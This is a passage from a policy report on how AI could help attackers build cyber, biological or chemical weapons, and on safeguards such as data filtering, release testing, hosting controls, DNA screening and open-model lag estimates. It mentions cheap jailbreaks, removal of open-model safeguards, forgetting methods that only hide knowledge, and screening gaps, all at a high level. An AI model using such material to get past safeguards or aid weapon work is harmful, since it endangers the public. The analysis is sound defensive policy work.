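Moonshot tried filtering on a large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company removed data about hacking from the training text and from later training exercises, and it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. If the score is the share of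 tasks completed, filtering doubled the number of failures. But the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. Hacking may also be unusually hard to filter out, because a model that can write good software already has most of the skills needed to break it.

Filtering should work best against novices who want to make known weapons, because a developer can remove the facts they need from the model's training data. It doesn't stop a trained scientist from giving the model the missing papers and asking it to reason about them. Filtering is even less effective against new weapons, because no documents about them exist to remove. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Anthropic claims that a model trained on another model's answers can gain such abilities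 even when the answers contain little biology or hacking, which suggests that they sometimes can.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards would take almost as much work to remove as training the model again. Progress has been slow. Some methods try to make a trained model forget dangerous subjects, but later tests found that they mostly hid the knowledge and that a little further training brought it back. Even a model that had truly forgotten the material could relearn it from a user who supplied it. A newer idea is to concentrate dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published file. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised chips is at an even earlier stage.

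Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and patience can undo the safeguards of any open model, and that the realistic goal is therefore to make removing them difficult. This could still keep out an amateur or a small cell, unless a skilled team removes the safeguards and shares the result. It would do little to stop a state laboratory.

### Testing before release

Because a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, it has to assess the worst-case danger beforehand by attacking the model as a hostile user would and measuring what it can do without its safeguards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. CAISI instead tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and described its findings on safeguards as a lower bound. Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of frontier open-weight models to try to remove its own models' safeguards and publish the results.

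Tse and colleagues add that the standard for release should be stricter for open models. A closed model with a worrying ability can be sold with filters and account checks, but the same ability in an open model is available to everyone. They would publish a model if the risk were broadly acceptable even after malicious modification. They would first give a riskier model to vetted researchers or offer it only through the company's own service, and they would not release a model that crossed one of their red lines.

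Z.ai followed part of this plan with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last. Z.ai helped write the framework that praises this release, so the praise isn't independent. A staged release only delays publication unless the developer is willing to stop at one of the stages.

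Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer that wrongly judges a closed model to be safe can partly correct the mistake, but users of an open model may find better ways of drawing out its abilities years after the last test. Zhang also points out that government bodies regard restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that nobody has settled what should trigger it.

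The law offers a little protection against misuse of open-weight models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of open models to do their safety work before release, because they can't monitor use afterwards. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that help find software flaws. The proposal concerns hacking, and it isn't clear whether publishing a general model's weights would count as an export.

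### Duties for the firms that host models

After a model is published, only the companies between it and its users can still limit access. Some, such as Hugging Face, host the files for download and can refuse versions with the safeguards removed. Most people will not look far beyond the biggest sites, but other sites can host the same files, and people who already have a copy keep it. Tse and colleagues note that the original developer's conditions of use often disappear when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version.

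Firms that run open models for paying customers have more control. They can check who the customer is, keep records, and cut off someone who is using a stripped model at scale, much as Anthropic can with Claude. In the hardware example, anyone who can't afford 18 chips or find an engineer has to go through such a firm to use the largest models, so these checks could hold back individuals and small groups. They wouldn't affect a state with its own servers. They would also miss most people who rent bare chips, because the rental company may not know which model is running on them.

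No worldwide rule binds hosting firms, and a rule in one country would push suspicious customers to hosts in another. Checks on customers would also become less effective as models of a given ability get smaller, because a model that fits on one chip can be run without a hosting firm.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open models have many benefits, and almost none of their users are interested in weapons. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Speakers of languages that the big developers neglect can adapt one to their own language. Researchers who study how models work often need the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Many of the remedies above came from work on open models.

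Economic estimates are less solid. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent of countries' GDP in the long run, but they admit there is little direct evidence for open AI models.

Open models also address the complaint about concentrated power. Washington held back Mythos 5, but no government can hold back a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot argues that open models also improve security, because they let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

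That defence of open models does not work as well for biology as for hacking. Once an open model finds a software flaw, the software's owner can repair it, sometimes within days. Zhang doubts the defence even for hacking, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. If an open model helped somebody make a new pathogen, doctors might use the same model to design a vaccine faster, but it would do little to shorten the months of trials and manufacturing.

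The harder dispute is over how much any single release adds. Defenders of openness can argue that rogue actors already have other open models, and that in July 2026 FAR.AI could find a way past Grok 4.5's safeguards for an estimated $58. On this view, releasing another open model of similar ability changes little, and withholding it would hurt honest users without hindering rogue actors. This argument is sound for a model that matches existing ones, but not for the first open model to cross an important capability threshold, because no earlier open model offers the same abilities. It can also mislead over time if each developer compares its model only with the last open one, since small increases add up. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline. Developers of open models have more reason to do the same, because they can't correct a mistake after release.

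## What would a group with the AI still need to make a weapon?

A group with a capable AI would still need dangerous materials, equipment, experienced staff, somewhere to test, a means of delivery, money and enough secrecy to finish. The AI can help with planning and with working out why something failed, but it can't supply plutonium or stop the police from intervening. Governments with laboratories already have much of what the AI can't provide, so it probably adds more to their work than to a terrorist group's.

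### What an adviser can replace

| Requirement | Where an AI adviser could help | What the group would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Searching for suppliers, explaining the rules | Get past licences, guards and checks on orders |
| Equipment | Choosing, setting up and repairing machines | Buy them without attracting attention |
| Practical skill | Explaining a technique, suggesting why an attempt failed | Practise |
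| Testing | Planning experiments, interpreting results | Carry them out safely where nobody notices |
| Delivery | General engineering and calculation | Try the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Secrecy | Answering questions the group would otherwise ask an outside expert | Hide purchases, smells, accidents and doubters |
| Money | Fraud, fewer salaries | Pay for premises, machines and materials |

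In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to help terrorists raise money mainly through scams such as fake charities and forged documents.

A group has to meet all seven requirements, so making some of them easier helps less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. If an AI raised the chance for two of them to 90 per cent, the overall chance would roughly triple but still be only about 2.5 per cent (0.9² × 0.5⁵).

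Suppose that a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five requirements that the AI doesn't ease, and an even chance of meeting each of the other two. The same AI would raise its overall chance from about 15 per cent to 48. Both actors' chances triple, but the state gains 33 percentage points and the terrorist group less than two. A real state would probably start with better than even odds on all seven requirements, so its gain would be smaller. Even so, help with one obstacle raises the overall chance most for an actor that can already get past the others.

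### Can a chatbot teach practical skill?

People disagree most about practical skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, such as how a healthy cell culture looks or when an instrument is giving a false reading. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose categories of novice, sub-expert and expert Zhang borrowed, thinks practical skill was decisive even in state weapons programmes, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a Guardian analysis in October 2026.

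The main challenge to this view comes from tests of troubleshooting, in which AI models have beaten expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities. Rob Wiblin discussed one such result with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange in January 2026, and said in his introduction that the old reassurance about tacit knowledge was "crumbling". Moulange thinks AI gives the most dangerous help to people of middling skill, not to amateurs.

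A high score on such a test shows that a model can read a description of a failed experiment and suggest the cause, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. The person still has to notice what went wrong, describe it correctly and carry out the advice. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had this kind of help and still didn't finish. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). AI probably shortens the time people need to learn laboratory skills, but they still have to learn them.

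### Aum Shinrikyo

No terrorist group has tried harder to build weapons of mass destruction than Aum Shinrikyo. The cult recruited graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine, and its followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. From 1990 it tried repeatedly to spread disease in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. It did better with chemistry. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway and killed 13. (Some counts of the subway attack differ. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* gives 19, which may include early figures for Matsumoto.)

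Aum's biological programme failed partly because its staff didn't understand their own material. The anthrax that the cult sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a harmless strain used in an animal vaccine. A good AI adviser might well have caught that mistake. It might also have given Aum expertise that its money couldn't buy. The cult trusted only its inner circle with the work, so it used loyal members with the wrong training and couldn't ask outside specialists what they were doing wrong. A model running on the cult's own computers could have advised them without revealing the programme to anyone who might report it.

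AI would have done less for the chemical programme, because the cult's chemist already knew how to make sarin in small amounts. Aum also built a factory to produce it by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly, and its leaks made neighbours complain of the smell. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and Aum destroyed its stock. When it expected a police raid that March, it hurriedly made a new batch, which was impure, and it had only crude means of releasing it. An AI could have advised on the factory's faults, but the members would still have had to run dangerous machinery without accidents, and the police would still have been coming. With more time and a purer product, Aum could have killed many more people than the 13 who died, so AI might have mattered if it had let Aum finish before the newspaper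 story.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. If the FBI was right, the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for about two decades and had a flask of the relevant strain in his laboratory. AI would have added almost nothing, because he already had the material, equipment and skill, and his job gave him a reason to be in the laboratory at night. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

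Ivins's job gave him access to a dangerous strain, which anyone without such a job would have had to obtain. After the attacks, the United States tightened the rules on who may hold such organisms. An AI adviser can't get somebody through a background check, although a group might recruit or plant an employee who has passed one. Insiders therefore matter as much for getting materials as for getting model weights.

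### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union could meet all seven requirements, but its programme was still slow. The government set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s under the cover of civilian medical research. According to Ken Alibek, its deputy director, who later defected, more than 30,000 people eventually worked for it. The wider Soviet programme tested agents in the open on an island in the Aral Sea, which no terrorist group could do for long without someone noticing.

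Know-how was hard to pass on within the Soviet bioweapons programme. Ouagrham-Gormley's research describes how a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was assigned to produce an anthrax weapon that a military laboratory had already developed. The plant had the written procedures, but it still needed specialists from the original laboratory and several more years. Secrecy rules made this worse, because scientists couldn't learn from colleagues whose work they weren't allowed to know about.

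AI might have helped Biopreparat more than it would have helped Aum. Soviet genetics had fallen decades behind because Stalin's government had suppressed it, and the programme's founders wanted to catch up with Western molecular biology. A modern model could have taught trained biologists much of what they had missed and searched the foreign literature in minutes. The programme had the staff, animals, laboratories and test sites to act on the answers, though scale-up and testing would still have taken years.

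The Soviet biological weapons program's size and funding also helped keep it secret. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the truth was not officially admitted until 1992, by Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president. Western governments learned the extent of Biopreparat only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A terrorist group that caused a similar accident would not be able to keep operating for another 13 years.

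### The MI5 warning, and why states may gain most

Of all the ways people could misuse AI, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave the "greatest weight" to its potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons". He said this in his annual speech on 13 October 2026, as quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, and added that AI had not yet done this. MI5 has already caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods, and it is setting up an AI Threat Assessment Centre with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

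Answering questions afterwards, McCallum distinguished two dangers: that people of "comparatively low sophistication" might gain abilities if companies' safeguards fail, and that AI could produce pathogens nobody has seen before. He didn't present either as a current danger, and he gave no public evidence of how likely they are. He may know more than he can say, but a security chief also has reasons to warn early rather than late.

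Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told the Guardian that the more immediate concern is organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and suitable laboratories. Enikos and Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* both report that AI amplifies these groups' expertise but does not remove the need for it. She sees practical experience, materials, testing and large-scale production as continuing obstacles for everyone else. A longer-term worry in the same analysis is that very skilled teams might design entirely new pathogens or toxins for which no treatment exists.

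The evidence mostly supports Lentzos on who can use the help. Anthropic's tests found that experts saved time while novices couldn't spot the model's mistakes, and the missile group in Yemen that used Claude already had a rocket to launch. It's much harder to say how much difference the help makes to a state. The French virologist Marc Eloit said he had seen nothing in Anthropic's five biology cases that couldn't have been done without AI, though he thinks there is a real risk that AI will help scientists discover new ways of making pathogens more harmful. Wain-Hobson quotes both remarks in *Anthropic Park 2*, along with Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's funding and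 affiliations, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

Wain-Hobson thinks these commentators gave too little weight to the users' efforts to hide who they were, which he doesn't consider the behaviour of conscientious scientists. But concealment is weak evidence of weapons work, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in those countries and even a cancer researcher there would have to hide who they were to use it.

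Of the governments that Washington calls rogue, North Korea is probably the best equipped to build new weapons. It has nuclear weapons, and the US State Department says it also has an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2017 its agents used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the leader's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport. North Korea could use AI to improve these weapons without facing most of the obstacles in this section, and sanctions on equipment and reagents would slow it more than a shortage of advice.

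A state could also pass its results to a terrorist group. Byman and Subrahmanian think this unlikely even for Iran, which has close ties to armed groups across the Middle East. State sponsors generally prefer attacks they can deny and control.

### Controls on nuclear and chemical materials

The best way to stop a group that already has good advice is to keep it from getting materials. In the 1960s, young physicists at Livermore had a credible bomb design but no materials to build it.

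Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal stores and install cameras at sites that governments have declared, so that a government can't secretly divert enough for a bomb. Each country runs its own guards and locks to stop thieves. Police have seized small amounts of weapons-usable material since the Soviet Union collapsed, but no known seizure was large enough for a bomb.

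Nuclear safeguards work only where a government admits inspectors. North Korea has kept them out since 2009. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. Radioactive sources in hospitals and industry are less well protected, though a weapon made from one would probably cause more panic than deaths.

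Chemical controls have to allow for a huge legitimate trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. North Korea has not joined. More than 40 governments also coordinate export licences through the Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western companies. Aum bought its chemicals through front companies before the convention took effect. A similar purchase today would be more likely to raise questions, at least with a careful supplier in a member country.

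The main weakness for new weapons is that officials work from lists. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but a customs officer can't look up a substance that nobody has thought of. Members added the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had invented decades earlier, to the convention's lists only after Russian agents tried to kill a former spy with one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. If software like Urbina and colleagues' proposes a toxic molecule that nobody has made before, the lists won't include it and may not include its ingredients either.

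### Screening orders for DNA

Unlike uranium, an organism can be grown from a small sample. For some viruses, a skilled laboratory doesn't even need a sample, because it can rebuild the virus from DNA ordered from a company. Synthesis screening is meant to control that route. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an employee investigates and can refuse the order.

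Most of this screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, says they account for about 80 per cent of the market, so a buyer can look for a supplier among the rest. Membership doesn't guarantee that screening works either. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

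Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. An American framework of 2024 would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from firms that screen, but it did not require firms to screen orders from anyone else. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators from both parties have proposed a law covering all sellers. Britain issued non-binding guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with compulsory checks, but the European Parliament and member governments have to approve it. In a Guardian analysis in October 2026, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was still asking for stricter checks on genetic orders and limits on access to the most dangerous biological data.

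A screening law would leave some gaps. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so it may miss a project that a customer has split among several suppliers. Laboratories can also buy machines that print short pieces of DNA, which will go unscreened unless the machine itself screens them. Screening also does nothing to stop someone who already has the organism, as a state laboratory or an insider like Ivins would.

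AI weakens screening and could also strengthen it. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal Science that screening software often missed versions of known toxins that AI had redesigned. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team made none of the toxins. A completely new weapon would be harder to catch because it would resemble nothing in the database.

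### Would terrorists choose such a weapon?

Byman and Subrahmanian doubt that most terrorists would try to build such a weapon. In their CSIS brief, they note that guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. These weapons are cheap and usually work. A group that experiments with something complicated risks embarrassment, lost money and discovery, since every test and purchase gives the police another chance to find it. Groups with political aims would also kill their own supporters if they spread a contagious disease.

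Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies should worry as much about ordinary attacks as about weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists have already used chatbots for help with explosives, he writes, and better information can make an ordinary bombing far deadlier. The Oklahoma City bombers of 1995, who had military training and detailed manuals, killed 168 people.

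Terrorists may have settled for simple weapons because they couldn't get chemical, biological or radiological ones. McCallum said many terrorists "would dearly love" to have such weapons but have found them hard to get. Al-Qaeda sought them before 2001, and the Islamic State made crude mustard gas. In 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor and others whom they accused of plotting to make the toxin ricin. The suspects had reportedly consulted chatbots, though it isn't clear that the answers helped, and they never used the poison. People who want these weapons would presumably go further if making them became easier.

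But AI also makes guns and bombs easier to use, so a group has a new reason to switch to a biological weapon only if AI reduces the difficulty of that weapon by more than it reduces the difficulty of a bombing. For a group that wants publicity or political concessions, that seems unlikely soon, because advice doesn't remove most of the hard parts of a biological weapon.

The comparison doesn't apply to attackers who want to kill as many people as possible. Byman and Subrahmanian see the greater danger in cults and in people whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society as a whole and have no supporters to protect. Such people have seldom had Aum Shinrikyo's money, scientists and discipline. A capable AI could let a few of them work with fewer scientists, but they would still need a laboratory and years without a police raid.

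## How much does controlling access reduce the risk, and for how long?

A rogue actor who can't jailbreak or steal a company's best model will probably have to wait four to eight months for an open-weight model of similar general ability. How much that wait reduces the risk depends mainly on what governments and companies do with the time. They have used some of it to repair software, but they have been slow to prepare for biological weapons.

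### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's highest-scoring open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

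Epoch AI's estimate that open models catch up in four months is generous to them. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

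The method also starts counting too late to judge danger, which begins on the first day somebody has a new ability. It counts from the last day an older closed model was still at the front. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.0 and stayed at or near the top until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. An open model, GLM-5.1, almost matched GPT-5 on 7 April 2026 with 149.9, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April with 151.6. Open models were therefore about five months behind counting from when Gemini overtook GPT-5, but about eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release.

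Eight months is the better estimate to use for a danger threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology as a precaution. If general ability is a fair guide to biological ability, the head start at that level ended in about April 2026.

The real gap may be larger than these scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to public questions, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. The post's data are imperfect, as its authors admit. People who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting firms, and a firm that runs a model badly would make the gap look bigger than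 it is.

The best measurement for hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The testers didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

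Other measurements of the lag in hacking ability are close to this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Earlier that year, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. None of these measurements shows that open models will soon match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for biology or chemistry.

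### Falling prices

Once an ability exists, using it gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. AISI also found large cost differences between models at the same point in time. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

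The difference between 28 cents and $12.50 hardly matters to someone who needs one answer, but it does matter to an attacker who wants to make thousands of attempts or run many copies of a model for weeks. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal group could afford many such attacks.

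The hardware needed to run a model at home has also become cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 per cent on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

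### A worked timeline

Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2 in January 2027, and its developer lets only vetted customers use the dangerous ability. The table applies the measured lags, then doubles them in case public tests understate the gap as much as the LessWrong post suggests.

| Event | Measured lag | Date | Date if the lag is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
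| Closed model crosses the threshold | none | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Open model of similar ability appears | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 | September 2027 to March 2028 |
| A model of similar ability runs on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | July 2027 to January 2028 | January 2028 to January 2029 |

These dates rest on five assumptions:

- Abilities useful for weapons spread as fast as general ability and hacking skill.
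- At least one capable developer keeps publishing its best weights. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a decision by a few companies or by the Chinese government could push every date back.
- Nobody leaks or steals the closed model.
- The developer notices when its model crosses the threshold. If the company notices three months late, defenders lose three months of warning.
- The finding about gaming cards, which is more than a year old, still holds for models that work through long tasks.

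The times in the second and third rows are fairly close because small models have been catching up almost as fast as large ones. The second row shows how long a state would wait, since it can afford the chips for a large model, and the third shows how long an individual would wait.

Some actors would face no delay, because they could jailbreak a closed model or steal its weights. Access controls therefore delay a small terrorist cell much longer than a capable state, which would also gain more from the model.

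A group would also get the model long before it had a weapon. If it could start only when an open model came out, its laboratory work would delay a weapon beyond the dates in the table, although better models released in the meantime would help with that work.

### The argument that control only buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputes Hendrycks and colleagues' view that governments can prevent AI-assisted attacks indefinitely by keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. She accepts that AI may make attacks with new bioweapons much easier and that some people will attempt them.

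She distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the best model can do at the time, and governments can track it because training the best model always takes huge amounts of computing. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making smallpox. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of reproducing it then drops fast. The ability to help build weapons is a fixed-capability target, so controlling the best model of 2030 doesn't help much if the best model of 2027 was already dangerous enough and can by then run on a laptop.

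Toner writes that if the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation, even though they had a physical bottleneck to rely on.

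Toner still sees some use in controlling access. She calls the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when everybody has it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the release of open models for a limited time, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

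Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. For example, a city can adapt by getting better at detecting outbreaks early and treating them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy, and recommends AI-based defences such as models trained to spot malicious DNA designs.

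*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how the falling price of AI could spread weapons, which it calls "Proliferation by Default", uses the same facts to support the opposite policy: governments must step in before powerful systems spread. Both sides agree that abilities get cheaper, but they disagree about whether society can adapt quickly enough and whether a government could enforce a lasting ban without spying on everyone who owns a good computer. Toner is surely right that a ban would need more and more surveillance. But she admits her own strategy could fail if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if somebody finds a method that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

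### What delay does besides buying time to prepare

Delay can also stop some attacks altogether. As an invented example, suppose the police have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a group planning an attack. If the group has to wait six months for a model it needs, it has about a 26 per cent chance of being caught in that time (1 − 0.95⁶). Some members will also lose interest or fall out with one another. Delay only helps against groups that need the model and start planning before it is openly released.

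Barriers may deter opportunists more than committed attackers. Byman and Subrahmanian, in their CSIS brief, expect extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opportunist may give up when a chatbot refuses, or use an ordinary weapon instead. A state programme that expects to run for ten years has little reason to give up over an eight-month delay.

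The other main reply to Toner is that some abilities may continue to require a lot of computing power. This seems most likely for long tasks, which take a model more work to complete. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million. A group that had a model's weights would still need enough computing power to use them at full strength. AISI also found a larger gap between open and closed models on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, although it can't say whether the open models lacked hacking skill or lost track of the task.

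Open developers might also fall further behind as training gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Chinese companies can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

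Cost will probably protect some abilities for a few years, not permanently. 

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception because, as even *AI and Cheap Weapons* accepts, expert advice doesn't remove the cost of enrichment and manufacturing. New biological weapons are a less certain case. The experiments needed to develop them won't get cheaper as fast as AI, but they don't require anything on the scale of a uranium industry.

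### What forecasters expected

The most useful attempt to put numbers on the risk is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with good forecasting records, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They gave separate estimates for different conditions, such as AI reaching a certain level of capability or governments adopting certain rules.

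The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year at the time. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Even with such AI, it fell back to 0.4 per cent if companies kept the models closed and well protected against jailbreaks and the law required synthesis screening.

Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it might have done so by April 2025. If it had, those experts misjudged the date by five years or more, and they may have misjudged the risk too, in either direction. Such events are too rare for anyone to check the forecast against past cases. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that models with good test scores help novices as much as the experts assumed.

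The survey can still show how much a delay is worth compared with a lasting defence. Take the median estimates at face value and assume the risk stays the same from year to year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be:

- 14.0 per cent if AI reaches the dangerous level at once and nobody responds (1 − 0.985¹⁰)
- 13.5 per cent if access controls hold the risk at 0.3 per cent for six months and it then rises to 1.5 per cent
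- 3.9 per cent if closed models, strong safeguards and compulsory screening keep it at 0.4 per cent throughout

A six-month delay reduces the risk by only half a percentage point if nobody uses it. The last figure is probably unachievable, because it assumes that capable models stay closed for ten years, and open models have been catching up in less than one. That figure also isn't a forecast of what screening alone would achieve. The benefit of using the delay well would fall between the second and third figures, depending on how much of the protection comes from measures that still work after the models spread.

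### Planning for the first attack

If most attackers are likely to use open models, stricter checks on closed ones will do little to stop them. War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that freely available models will drive many of the AI dangers that do not threaten human survival. These models are less powerful than the best closed ones, but they are good enough for many purposes and generally get less scrutiny.

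In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others imagine that the attack has already happened. They look for the mistakes by developers, governments and model distributors that made it possible, and describe two hypothetical attacks. They also make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

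Specific predictions about where controls will fail are more useful than a general warning, because a government can act on them before anybody knows whether they are right. No major attack of this kind has yet happened, though, so the predictions rest on what is known about models and safeguards, and an attacker who reads them can choose a different method.

### RAND's layered strategy

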